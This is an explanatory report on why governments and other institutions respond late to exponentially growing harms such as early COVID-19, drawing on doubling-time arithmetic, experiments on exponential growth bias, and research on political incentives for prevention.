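# Why institutions underreact to fast-growing risks while steady background harms are larger

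## How a small growing harm overtakes a large steady one

Governments and other institutions that protect the public divide money, staff and attention among harms that change in different ways over time. Some harms are large and steady, such as seasonal influenza, which kills people on a broadly similar scale each year. Others start tiny and multiply, as when an infection passes from one person to two and from two to four, or an introduced plant spreads from pond to pond. The steady harm is larger until late in this growth, often by a factor of hundreds, so an official who ranks problems by their present toll will put the growing harm near the bottom. Institutions have often responded late to growing harms. People disagree about why, and about whether responding late is always a mistake, but they agree on the arithmetic.

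### The overtaking time

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, so that the increase is proportional to the present size. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double. If a harm has size x₀ at the start and doubling time d, then after time t its size is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings so far. Exponential growth doesn't have to be fast. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Microbial Primer* that an epidemic can grow exponentially and still add cases slowly at first. A harm that doubles every four years follows the same curve as one that doubles every four days, but over a longer time.

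Now put a background harm beside it, meaning a familiar harm whose yearly toll changes little, and call its size B. The overtaking time T is the time until the growing harm equals B, if growth continues. Setting x(T) equal to B gives 2^(T/d) = B/x₀, and taking logarithms to base 2 (which count doublings) gives

T = d · log₂(B/x₀)

Suppose a steady harm kills 10,000 people a week, and a new one kills 10 a week and doubles every 3 days. The steady toll and the doubling time are both realistic. WHO's *Influenza (seasonal)* (2025) puts respiratory deaths from seasonal influenza at 290,000 to 650,000 a year worldwide, or about 5,600 to 12,500 a week. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every 3 days on average, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days, before governments restricted contact.

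The steady harm is 1,000 times as large as the new one. Since log₂(1,000) is just under 10, the new harm overtakes it after ten doublings, which take about 30 days. On day 15, the new harm kills 320 people a week, only about 3% of the background. By day 27, it kills a little over half as many people as the background harm. Most of the rise comes in the last few doublings. King and colleagues illustrate this with an Olympic swimming pool. If one drop of water doubles every 10 seconds, the pool overflows in 6 minutes, but a minute before that it is only about 1.5% full.

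A week contains 7/3 doublings, so each week of delay multiplies the weekly toll by 2^(7/3), or about five.

In the formula, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the starting size. The starting size sits inside the logarithm, so an authority that has missed half the deaths, and really faces 20 a week, has only 3 days less before the overtaking. The doubling time multiplies the whole logarithm, so overestimating it by half delays the expected overtaking by half. Pellis and colleagues found that estimates of 5 to 7 days dominated the early literature on COVID-19. A planner who assumed 6 days in the example, instead of the true 3, would expect the overtaking on day 60 and a weekly toll of 320 on day 30, when the true toll would be 10,240. The epidemiologist Kucharski explains in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that a virus variant that spreads 50% more easily soon kills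 more people than one that is 50% more deadly, because the extra deadliness multiplies deaths only once, while the extra spread compounds. Kucharski advises counting doublings instead of cases. Doublings accumulate in a straight line, and ten of them make roughly a thousandfold increase.

(All this compares weekly tolls. Someone who compares running totals will see the crossing later still. By day 30 the new harm in the example has killed about 6,300 people and the steady one nearly 43,000, and the totals do not meet until around day 40.)

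### Old figures and slow measures

An institution has less time to act than the overtaking time, because its figures are old and its measures take time to show results. Pellis and colleagues found that the effect of distancing measures typically did not show in case counts for at least 9 days, which is three doublings, or an eightfold rise. To see growth slow by day 30 in the example, an authority has to act by day 21, when the new harm is 13% of the background. The lag is longer for deaths, because people who die of an infection caught it weeks earlier.

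The figures also arrive late. In spring 2020 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles death registrations for England and Wales, published each week's count 11 days after the week ended. At a 3-day doubling time, deaths grow nearly 13-fold in 11 days. With the two lags combined, an agency that reads a figure of 100 deaths a week and acts the same day should expect roughly 10,000 a week before its measures have a visible effect.

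England and Wales came close to living through the example. On 31 March 2020, ONS's *Deaths registered weekly in England and Wales, provisional* (2020) reported 103 deaths involving COVID-19 in the week ending 20 March, up from 5 the week before. The average for that week over the previous five years, from all causes together, was 10,573. So the new disease stood at 1% of the background, and total deaths for the year so far were actually 4,869 below average. According to ONS's bulletin for the week ending 3 April 2020, the next two weekly counts were 539 and 3,475. The second of those weeks was already under way when the figure of 103 came out. (The government also had faster daily counts, but they covered only hospital patients who had tested positive.)

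Weekly deaths involving COVID-19 rose from 103 to 3,475 in two weeks, doubling about every 2.8 days. Had they kept doubling every 3 days from 103, they would have passed the all-cause average around the second week of April. But growth slowed after the lockdown of 23 March, and ONS's bulletin for the week ending 17 April 2020 gives 6,213 and then 8,758 deaths involving COVID-19 for the following two weeks. The last figure is 83% of the five-year all-cause average, up from 1% four weeks earlier. Total deaths that week were 22,351, more than twice the usual number.

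### Growth with a ceiling

No harm doubles forever. An epidemic runs short of people it can still infect, and an invading species runs short of habitat. Logistic growth is the simplest model of this: growth that starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. With K for the ceiling, and d now standing for the doubling time at the outset, the formula is

x(t) = K · x₀ · 2^(t/d) / (K − x₀ + x₀ · 2^(t/d))

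While the harm is much smaller than K, the denominator is almost exactly K, so the two Ks cancel and leave the exponential formula. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) treats exponential growth as the special case in which K becomes arbitrarily large.

The table runs the example three ways, each starting at 10 deaths a week with an initial doubling time of 3 days.

| Day | No ceiling | Ceiling of 50,000 a week | Ceiling of 5,000 a week |
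|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 320 | 318 | 301 |
| 21 | 1,280 | 1,248 | 1,021 |
| 30 | 10,240 | 8,501 | 3,362 |
| 45 | 327,680 | 43,382 | 4,925 |

The harm with the ceiling of 5,000 never overtakes the background. It is still serious, because it adds half as many deaths again to the steady toll. The harm with the ceiling of 50,000 overtakes on day 31, one day later than it would with no ceiling. So a ceiling K below the background prevents the overtaking, and a ceiling well above the background barely delays it.

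On day 15 nobody can tell the columns apart, because the counts in the first and last differ by 19 deaths, and chance alone would typically move a weekly count of 320 by about 18. By day 21 the gap looks wide, but an observer has to estimate the doubling time from the same data, and plain exponential growth with a doubling time of 3.15 days would also give a count of about 1,020 on that day.

Better statistics help less than one might hope. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a logistic fit to only early and middle observations left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, adds that fitting programs often put the ceiling too low, because they flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. An institution relying on such a fit would therefore tend to underestimate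 how large a growing harm will become. The survey recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, ran into the same difficulty with a different model, one that tracks infection in a population partly under confinement. They fitted it to Spanish COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the national lockdown. The model matched the past well, but its forecasts diverged, giving a 26% chance that the measures would halt the growth and a 74% chance that they would only slow it. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its restrictions on 30 March, so the peak does not show whether those odds were right. Stronger evidence comes from a test on artificial data without any errors, in which the forecasts still spread widely. Castro and colleagues also warn against taking comfort when a curve begins to bend, because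 growth may still be exponential, only slower.

An institution can get a usable estimate of a harm's doubling time from a few weeks of counts, but it can learn very little from them about how large the harm will be when it stops growing.

### What counts as underreaction

Underreaction is a response that is slower or smaller than the information available at the time justified. The political scientist Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, similarly defines policy underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk, or no response at all. Maor also distinguishes policymakers who underestimate a risk from those who estimate it accurately and still respond too little, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for the other.

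Whether an institution underreacted depends on the evidence it had at the time. Two health ministries on day 15 of the example could each see 320 deaths a week, doubling every 3 days, and decide to wait. If the ceiling turns out to be 5,000 deaths a week in one country and 50,000 in the other, the second country suffers far more. But the ministries made the same choice on the same evidence, so either both underreacted or neither did. The eventual size of a harm therefore doesn't settle whether an institution underreacted. Similarly, a ministry that imposes burdensome measures against a risk that would have stayed small has responded to a false alarm, but the response may still have been right on the evidence it had.

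Official inquiries try to apply this standard, though always with hindsight. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (2025), which covers political decision-making in the pandemic, Hallett assessed whether decisions "were reasonable and made on the best available information". She accepted that ministers at first lacked data and a full understanding of the epidemic, but still summed up the response as "too little, too late".

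A ministry with counts of 80, 160 and 320 on days 9, 12 and 15 knows that the new harm is 3% of the old one and doubling every three days, so it cannot defend itself by citing only the 3%. But the ministry cannot work out from the doubling time alone how much to spend or whom to confine. Those decisions depend on the chance that the ceiling is high, how burdensome the measures are, and whether they would still work later, and reasonable people weigh these factors differently.

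The institutions in this report are governments, their agencies, international bodies such as the World Health Organization, and companies. Each responds through a chain of people and rules, so it can underreact even when someone inside understands the risk. A staff epidemiologist may correctly work out in the first week when the growing harm will overtake the steady one, while the organisation does nothing for a month.

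There are four competing views of how institutions treat growing harms. The first is that people, including officials, misjudge exponential growth by picturing something closer to a straight line (psychologists call this exponential growth bias), so they don't foresee that a growing harm will overtake a steady one. The second is that many officials do foresee it, but incentives and procedures delay them. The third is that larger present harms should come first, as commentators argued in January 2020 when they compared the new coronavirus with influenza, and that much of what looks like underreaction is sensible priority-setting. The fourth is that institutions should act early on harms that multiply, while those harms are still small and nobody can yet say how large they will get.

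## The view that people misjudge exponential growth

The simplest explanation for late action is that people underestimate how fast a harm will grow. Someone with exponential growth bias can know the latest case count and how fast it is rising, yet expect 15,000 cases next month when the correct projection is a million. Officials who make this error will rank a growing harm below a steady one until the two are nearly equal, and so will the voters whose support they need.

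Psychologists and economists have studied the bias since the 1970s, and their experiments leave little doubt that it exists. There is much less evidence about institutions, because nearly all the participants were students or members of the public answering questions online.

### Experiments before the pandemic

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people exponentially growing numbers and asked them to estimate by intuition how the growth would continue. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report the result as it is usually given: 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

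Hamann argued in a 2022 critique that the "correct answer" in this experiment was faulty, which puts both percentages in doubt. The finding that people underestimated is harder to overturn. If the true answer were only a fifth of the one the experimenters used, two-thirds of the participants would still have given less than half the true answer. The experimenters' answer would have to be more than ten times too high for none of those people to have underestimated. The later experiments don't depend on that answer. Some compare people's answers with counts from a real epidemic. Others state a growth rate, so the correct answer can be calculated, or compare randomly assigned groups with each other, which requires no correct answer.

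Wagenaar then looked for presentations that would remove the error. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) summarizes his work with Timmers on duckweed spreading over a pond, which is easier to picture than a column of figures. People underestimated that growth too. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that extra data points did not improve people's forecasts, so a few more weeks of figures may not make a trend obvious to an agency. Using a falling series did help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up to the 1975 experiment, reports that people extrapolate falling series much more easily than rising ones.

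Economists took up the subject because compound interest also grows exponentially. In a 2009 study of household finance, Stango and Zinman described the bias as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Research in this field links the bias to lower savings and net worth. Levy and Tasoff added that people with the bias tend not to know they have it. Summarising this work, Lammers and colleagues write that those who know least about exponential growth are especially confident in their wrong forecasts, and that the bias persists when researchers pay for correct answers.

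Each of these pairs of researchers also wrote down a formula for the bias, which predicts people's answers without claiming to describe their thoughts. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, compare the three. If a quantity starts at x₀ and grows at a rate r per day, its true size after t days is x₀ · (1 + r)^t. In Stango and Zinman's formula, people shrink the exponent by a factor β between 0 and 1, and expect

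x₀ · (1 + r)^(βt)

so β is the share of the coming doublings that a person foresees. (Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula is the same, except that it also multiplies the whole estimate by a constant of at least 1.) Levy and Tasoff instead suppose that people blend the true curve with a straight line, giving the curve a weight w between 0 and 1:

w · x₀ · (1 + r)^t + (1 − w) · x₀ · (1 + rt)

The formulas imply very different delays for the earlier example, in which a new harm kills 10 people a week and doubles every 3 days (growth of 26% a day), while a steady harm kills 10,000 a week.

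| What a person expects | Weekly deaths expected on day 30 | Expected overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| True exponential growth | 10,240 | Day 30 |
| Equal blend of curve and line (w = 0.5) | 5,164 | Day 33 |
| Half the doublings (β = 0.5) | 320 | Day 60 |
| A straight line (w = 0) | 88 | After more than ten years |

A person whose forecast gives equal weight to the exponential curve and a straight line is only 3 days late, because the curve soon dominates the forecast. Someone who foresees only half the doublings is a month late, as is a planner who thinks the doubling time is twice as long as it is.

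### Experiments during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested the bias on a growing harm that their participants were living through. In the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days, Lammers and colleagues ran three experiments with Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first experiment, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The result fits exponential growth bias, but someone who had not followed the news would have produced much the same line by guessing a middling number and adding a bit each day.

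The other two experiments are stronger, because Lammers and colleagues randomly assigned people to different instructions. In the second experiment, one group first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases kept doubling every three days. This group then gave more accurate estimates for the past week and expressed more support for social distancing. In the third experiment, all participants were told the current number of cases and the doubling time, and forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half guessed directly, while the other half worked towards the answer in five steps of three days. The stepwise group's final estimates were 173% higher, or 2.7 times as high, a difference of about one and a half doublings out of five.

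People who forecast in steps also supported distancing and a lockdown more, but the evidence for this effect was weaker than for the effect on their estimates. If the instructions had made no difference, a gap in support at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.024), compared with less than 0.01% for the gap in estimates. The questionnaire also measured only stated support for a lockdown, which is easier to give than living under one.

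In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 people from 43 countries three real weekly case counts from an unnamed country and paid them for accurate forecasts of the next two. For the early phase of the outbreaks, the median forecast for the fifth week was 1,081 cases, while the actual counts averaged 9,189. For a later phase, the median forecast was 18,000 and the actual average was 55,934. On a logarithmic scale, which in effect counts doublings, the median participant missed 42% of the growth over one week and 46% over two. This corresponds to a β of a little over 0.5 in Stango and Zinman's formula, close to the case in the table where the expected overtaking comes a month late.

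Participants with larger errors reported staying at home less and avoiding gatherings less. They objected less when others broke safety rules and were more satisfied with their government's response. But they wore masks more, perhaps because people who go out more need them more. These are correlations, and Banerjee and colleagues did not design the study to show that the bias caused the behaviour.

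### Doubling times, graphs and teaching

If the error comes from doing hard arithmetic by intuition, asking the same question in an easier form should reduce it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested this on 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, while Switzerland's schools and non-essential shops were closed. The students read about a country with 974 cases, where protective measures could slow the growth from 26% a day to 9%. Each student saw either these growth rates or the equivalent doubling times of 3 and 8 days, and answered either in numbers of cases or in days. The table gives each group's median answer and the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

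| Question | Correct answer | Told growth rates | Told doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | About 1 million | 15,000 (90% erred) | 256,000 (67% erred) |
| Cases that measures would avoid in 30 days | About 985,000 | 8,600 (94% erred) | 82,000 (87% erred) |
| Days until 1 million cases without measures | 30 | 30 (42% erred) | 30 (21% erred) |
| Days that measures would gain | About 50 | 60 (44% erred) | 50 (36% erred) |

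At this speed, cases double ten times in thirty days. The median student shown a growth rate predicted growth equivalent to about four doublings, and the median student shown a doubling time predicted about eight. Linear growth would produce roughly 8,600 cases, so an answer of 15,000 is far closer to linear growth than to exponential growth. Students did worst when estimating how many cases the measures would prevent, which an authority has to estimate when deciding whether to act.

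Asking about time nearly removed the bias. The shares of students on the low side, 21% to 44%, do not indicate a general tendency to underestimate, because up to half would fall there even if the median answer were correct. Part of the improvement may come from the narrower range of plausible answers, since few people would guess 5,000 days, but institutions can still use the finding. A health ministry could ask its advisers when a new disease will kill as many people as influenza, and how many days a given measure would delay that point, instead of how many deaths to expect next month.

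Banerjee and colleagues found that people made larger errors when they saw case counts as a graph than as plain numbers. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. They did well on the linear trends but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, apparently because they sometimes mistook the curve for a quadratic, which steepens more slowly. A smooth curve reduced the error, but surveillance data are noisy. A logarithmic axis, on which equal steps multiply the value by the same factor and exponential growth appears as a straight line, also reduced the error.

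But logarithmic axes also cause errors. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 students in Lithuania invented COVID-19 curves for three countries. When the students were asked which of two other countries' paths the Czech Republic's cases would follow, 96% answered correctly with a logarithmic axis and 60% with an ordinary one. When they had to read how many cases Spain had on a given day, 86% were right with the ordinary axis and only 42% with the logarithmic one. An agency that wants readers to understand both current and future case counts probably has to publish both graphs.

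Attempts to correct the bias through teaching have had mixed results. Lammers and colleagues reduced it with a warning of a few sentences, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues with a short lesson on reading the axes, which helped computer science students more than language students. Other attempts did almost nothing. Knowing about the bias is probably not enough. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, most of the students who estimated case numbers guessed too low when growth was fast, although more than 80% of them said at the end that most others had done so. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their warning worked because the epidemic mattered to people personally, and point to earlier evidence that Israelis who had lived through hyperinflation were easier to correct. But Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite an experiment in which making the topic more relevant had little or no effect.

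### Whether expecting a slowdown is a mistake

Most of these experiments treat continued exponential growth as the right answer, but real growth eventually slows. Trend damping, the tendency to expect a trend to flatten, may therefore be a sensible habit. A person who has only seen growth that slowed has some reason to expect the same again.

A good forecast of damped growth can look terrible when it is compared with undamped growth. The harm that starts at 10 deaths a week would reach 327,680 a week by day 45 if nothing stopped it, but only 4,925 with a ceiling of 5,000. A forecast of 5,000 would be almost exactly right with the ceiling, but 98% too low without it.

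Trend damping is a particular problem for Banerjee and colleagues' study. Its counts came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain, which the researchers chose because the virus had hit them hard by 21 March 2020. Participants didn't know this, so one who allowed for the chance that an outbreak would die down would have made a reasonable forecast but still scored as biased, because the study included no outbreaks that had died down.

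The expectation that growth will slow does not explain the other experiments so easily. When Schonger and Sele replaced a growth rate with the equivalent doubling time, the median forecast rose from 15,000 to 256,000, though the wording should not affect whether students expect an epidemic to slow. Nor should forecasting in steps of three days make people less hopeful about a slowdown. In their first experiment, Lammers and colleagues asked about days that had already passed, so participants had no future slowdown to expect. So people do make an arithmetic error, but some of the gap between their forecasts and the exponential curve may be good judgement, and nobody has measured how much.

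(Trend damping may also explain why falling series are easier. A quantity that shrinks exponentially really does level off, towards zero, so someone who expects every trend to flatten will get it right.)

Even when officials sensibly expect growth to slow, they have only weak grounds for waiting. Early counts are a poor guide to the level at which growth will stop, so an official who expects it to stop soon can rely only on general experience of other harms.

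### From the public to institutions

The bias can explain late action only if it changes what people do, and a survey in four countries casts doubt on that. *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic* (Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 991 people in Chile, 1,500 in China, 775 in Italy and 3,614 in the United States, surveyed in April and May 2020. They were asked how long a flu would take to infect a city of a million people if it began with one person and each infected person infected two more per day. Between 13% and 22% chose three weeks, the answer the researchers counted as correct. In every country except Italy, more than half chose two months or longer.

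The researchers' answer of three weeks is also open to question. It is right if each person infects two others and then stops. But if the question is read literally, everyone infects two more people every day, so the total triples daily and passes a million on day 13, which makes "two weeks" correct. Accepting both answers raises the share who were right to between 21% and 31%, still a minority.

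Podkul and colleagues compared these answers with people's willingness to wear masks, avoid crowds, keep children home from school and stay away from hospitals. People who understood exponential growth better were generally no more willing to take these precautions. In China, those with the most mistaken answers were less willing to avoid crowds and wear masks, but in Italy, those with more accurate answers were less willing to wear masks. Worry about the virus predicted willingness much better than understanding of exponential growth did. Podkul and colleagues conclude that health campaigns should appeal to emotion instead of explaining growth rates.

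The data don't fully support that conclusion. Average willingness to wear a mask was already above 90% in Chile and China, so better understanding could not have raised it much. And a person who fails a puzzle about an imaginary flu may still have learned from the news that COVID-19 was spreading fast. When Lammers and colleagues changed what people believed about the actual epidemic, support for distancing rose, but not by enough to suggest that the bias was the main reason people resisted it. Together, the studies suggest that correcting the bias changes public opinion a little, and that fear probably changes it more.

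Direct evidence about experts and officials is scarce. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of five databases for studies of the bias in infectious disease, which found 11 experiments and one survey, too varied to combine statistically. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) compared laypeople with experts on the effects of economic growth, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite their study as evidence that expertise makes little or no difference to the bias. In another study they cite, professional ecologists read graphs less accurately with logarithmic axes than with ordinary ones. Education doesn't reliably protect people either. Ciccione and colleagues found smaller errors among participants who knew more mathematics, but in Banerjee and colleagues' study, people with university degrees made larger errors than people without.

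Schonger and Sele describe their students, mostly in fields such as law, medicine and architecture, as the kind of people who might one day hold elected office or staff hospitals. This is a fair reason to expect the bias among officials, but the study did not test officials. Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Responding Linearly in Nonlinear Problems*, recruited people with policy backgrounds, but their task was about how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, which involves a nonlinear relationship but not exponential growth.

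A more basic obstacle to applying the laboratory results to institutions is that Schonger and Sele asked their students not to use calculators, because they wanted to measure intuition. A health ministry has calculators and usually employs epidemic forecasters. One competent analyst with a spreadsheet can correct the arithmetic for everyone who reads the forecast.

Intuition still has some influence. Someone has to decide that a small harm deserves a forecast, and that person may well judge by the present toll. A minister can also disbelieve a correct forecast. If people who underestimate the growth are also more satisfied with their government, as Banerjee and colleagues found, a government that waits will face less pressure from voters just when early action would do the most good.

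It is hard to tell whether the bias delayed a particular decision. Lammers and colleagues cite President Trump, who in early 2020 dwelt on the low number of US infections and, in their view, did not appear to realise how quickly it could rise. But a leader who understands the growth may also play it down to avoid alarm or protect the economy. A forecast can also be too low for other reasons. The specialists who at first put COVID-19's doubling time at 5 to 7 days, about twice the true figure, were doing explicit calculations rather than relying on intuition. A record of officials who were given the right doubling time and still expected too few cases would be stronger evidence. If they expected the right number and waited anyway, something other than the bias held them back.

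## The view that incentives and procedures delay those who understand

A health minister can know to the day when a growing harm will overtake a steady one and still decide to wait. Early action immediately hurts people who notice it, such as shopkeepers who have to close. The benefits come weeks later, and if the measures work, most people never see the harm they avoided. Waiting looks safe because few people are dying yet, and if the growth stops by itself, the minister who waited will seem wise. On this view, correcting exponential growth bias would achieve little, because an accurate forecast does not change what the minister stands to lose.

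Procedures can cause delay even when everybody understands how fast a harm is growing and wants to act. Suppose an emergency measure needs two weeks of consultation, legal review and cabinet approval. If the harm is steady, the ministry loses two weeks of benefit and then faces a problem of the same size. But if the harm doubles every 3 days, the weekly toll is about 25 times as large by the time the measure is approved. A procedure that works tolerably for familiar problems can therefore be disastrous for a growing one.

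### Four kinds of underreaction

In *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, Maor separates these causes for risks that unfold over time while warnings repeat and escalate. Maor asks whether policymakers underestimate the risk, and whether the existing policy persists mainly because of something inside the organisation or outside it. Internal causes include the organisation's structure, decision rules and habits of thought, while external ones include a court, a legislature or a powerful ally. The combinations of answers give four kinds of underreaction.

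| Main obstacle | Policymakers estimate the risk accurately | Policymakers underestimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the organisation | Directed underreaction: a series of small adjustments | Symbolic underreaction: gestures that reassure people |
| Outside the organisation | Forced underreaction: a compromise with the outside constraint | No action |

Officials in the right-hand column also face obstacles, so correcting their forecasts alone moves them one column to the left, where they still underreact.

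Maor's example of the directed kind is Israel's preparation for the flotilla that tried to break its naval blockade of Gaza in May 2010. The army's chief of staff told the inner cabinet that he had no doubt the passengers would resist violently. But the prime minister never asked the National Security Council for an integrated plan, officials missed critical meetings, and nobody took minutes. Israeli forces boarded the ships and nine passengers died. The example of the forced kind is from October 1973, when Prime Minister Golda Meir knew that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. She rejected a pre-emptive strike because she expected it to deprive Israel of American help, and called up the reserves instead.

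In the symbolic case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission failed to foresee in 2008 that the investment bank Bear Stearns could suddenly run out of cash. As the crisis spread, it turned to measures such as a ban on short selling (betting that share prices will fall), which critics considered mostly for show. Sweden's response to the Asian tsunami of 26 December 2004 is the case of no action. About 30,000 Swedes were on holiday in Thailand at the time. The government held travel agencies responsible for bringing them home, and the first government planes arrived on 30 December.

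Maor calls these cases "plausibility probes" and chose them because their outcomes differed sharply. They show that each kind can occur, but not how often, and none involves a harm that grew by a constant factor. The 1973 case also shows how hard it can be to tell the kinds apart. Meir's defence minister still thought war unlikely that morning, so the government had no single estimate of the risk. Meir's fear also seems to have been justified, since Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, later said that Israel would have received no aid if it had struck first. If so, holding back may have been the right decision and therefore not an underreaction.

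### What voters reward

The next election is often the most important outside constraint on elected officials. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured whether American voters reward federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They used data on election results, disaster damage and federal spending from counties across the United States, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how the vote for the president's party varied with each kind of spending over the three years before an election. To do this, they compared each county with itself over time, removed national swings, and adjusted for disaster damage and the party's previous vote there.

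Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. Voters rewarded only the relief paid directly to individuals, and preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

Federal spending matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had supported the president's party more strongly received more relief spending but not more preparedness spending, as one would expect if politicians knew which kind of spending wins votes.

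Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1% increase over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so they also counted savings in later cycles, assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

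That $15 figure is an average over past projects. The next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates from $4 to $15. Preparedness pays for itself anywhere in these ranges, but $15 is a poor figure for budgeting.

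These results do not directly concern growing harms, because hurricanes and floods don't double every few days. But early action against a growing harm is almost entirely prevention, because few people need relief yet. If voters reward only relief, an official gains most from acting after the harm has become large. Malhotra similarly suggested on the political science site Good Authority that the United States was poorly equipped for a pandemic partly because politicians gain little or nothing from being ready.

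*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. In this model, even fully rational voters who are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention re-elect them at very high rates.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and only 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending, or declined to do so. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. Because people can overstate their good intentions in surveys, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters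 approved 82% of the 11 disaster-preparedness referendums that state legislatures put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, and a referendum puts the proposal on the ballot paper, but in an ordinary election few people know what their government has spent on flood defences. Voters can therefore favour prevention without rewarding officials for it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Some officials may thus be responding to an incentive they overestimate. Better polling might correct this mistake, which is about voters rather than how fast a risk grows, but officials would still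 have to get prevention noticed.

### Why nobody sees prevented harm

Healy and Malhotra point out that preparation goes unnoticed partly because voters cannot observe how bad a disaster would have been without it. The difficulty is greater when the harm is growing. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a ministry acts against the new disease on day 12, when 160 people a week are dying, and growth stops on day 21 at 1,280 a week. Without the measures, 10,240 people a week might have been dying by day 30. The public sees a disease that peaked at 13% of the familiar one's weekly deaths, along with the cost of the measures.

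A disease that would have levelled off at 1,280 a week without any action could leave almost the same record. So successful early action can look just like a false alarm afterwards, and the earlier the ministry acts, the less evidence it has that the danger was real. Comparison with a similar country that waited may help, if there is one. A ministry that waits risks less criticism, at least at first. Maor notes that decision makers are much harder to blame for doing nothing than for doing something.

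Governments sometimes spend heavily on prevention, usually after a vivid disaster. The United States invested in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California's voters approved bonds for flood defences, although experts had warned about the state's levees before the storm. Healy and Malhotra suspect that the effect fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern, though this question was narrower, which accounts for some of the fall. Vivid disasters also prompt action too late against a growing harm, because most of the doublings have happened by the time the harm causes one.

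### Counted harm, limited attention and sudden jumps

Budget procedures tend to favour harms that an agency already counts. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes a traditional account of budgeting in which officials start from last year's allocation and share any increase roughly equally among programmes. A new harm has no allocation to start from. Allocating money in proportion to counted deaths hardly helps, because on day 15 of the example the new disease causes 3% of the two diseases' current weekly deaths, but less than 1% of their deaths since day 0 and none of last year's.

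Rules of evidence can also delay action. If a regulator may restrict a product only after documenting a certain number of injuries, a steady background harm will have met the standard years ago, while a growing harm will meet it only late in its growth. These rules help guard against people who exaggerate a future risk to get money, since a steep projection is much easier to make up than a record of deaths.

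Jones and Baumgartner themselves emphasise attention. Policymakers have more information than they can use, so ideally they would combine many indicators, weighted by relevance and reliability, and adjust policy in proportion. In practice they tend to fix on one indicator and neglect the rest, which Jones and Baumgartner call "indicator lock". Policymakers then respond too little for a long time, until the gap between policy and reality is too wide to ignore and they rush to catch up with a large change. This pattern is known as disproportionate information processing.

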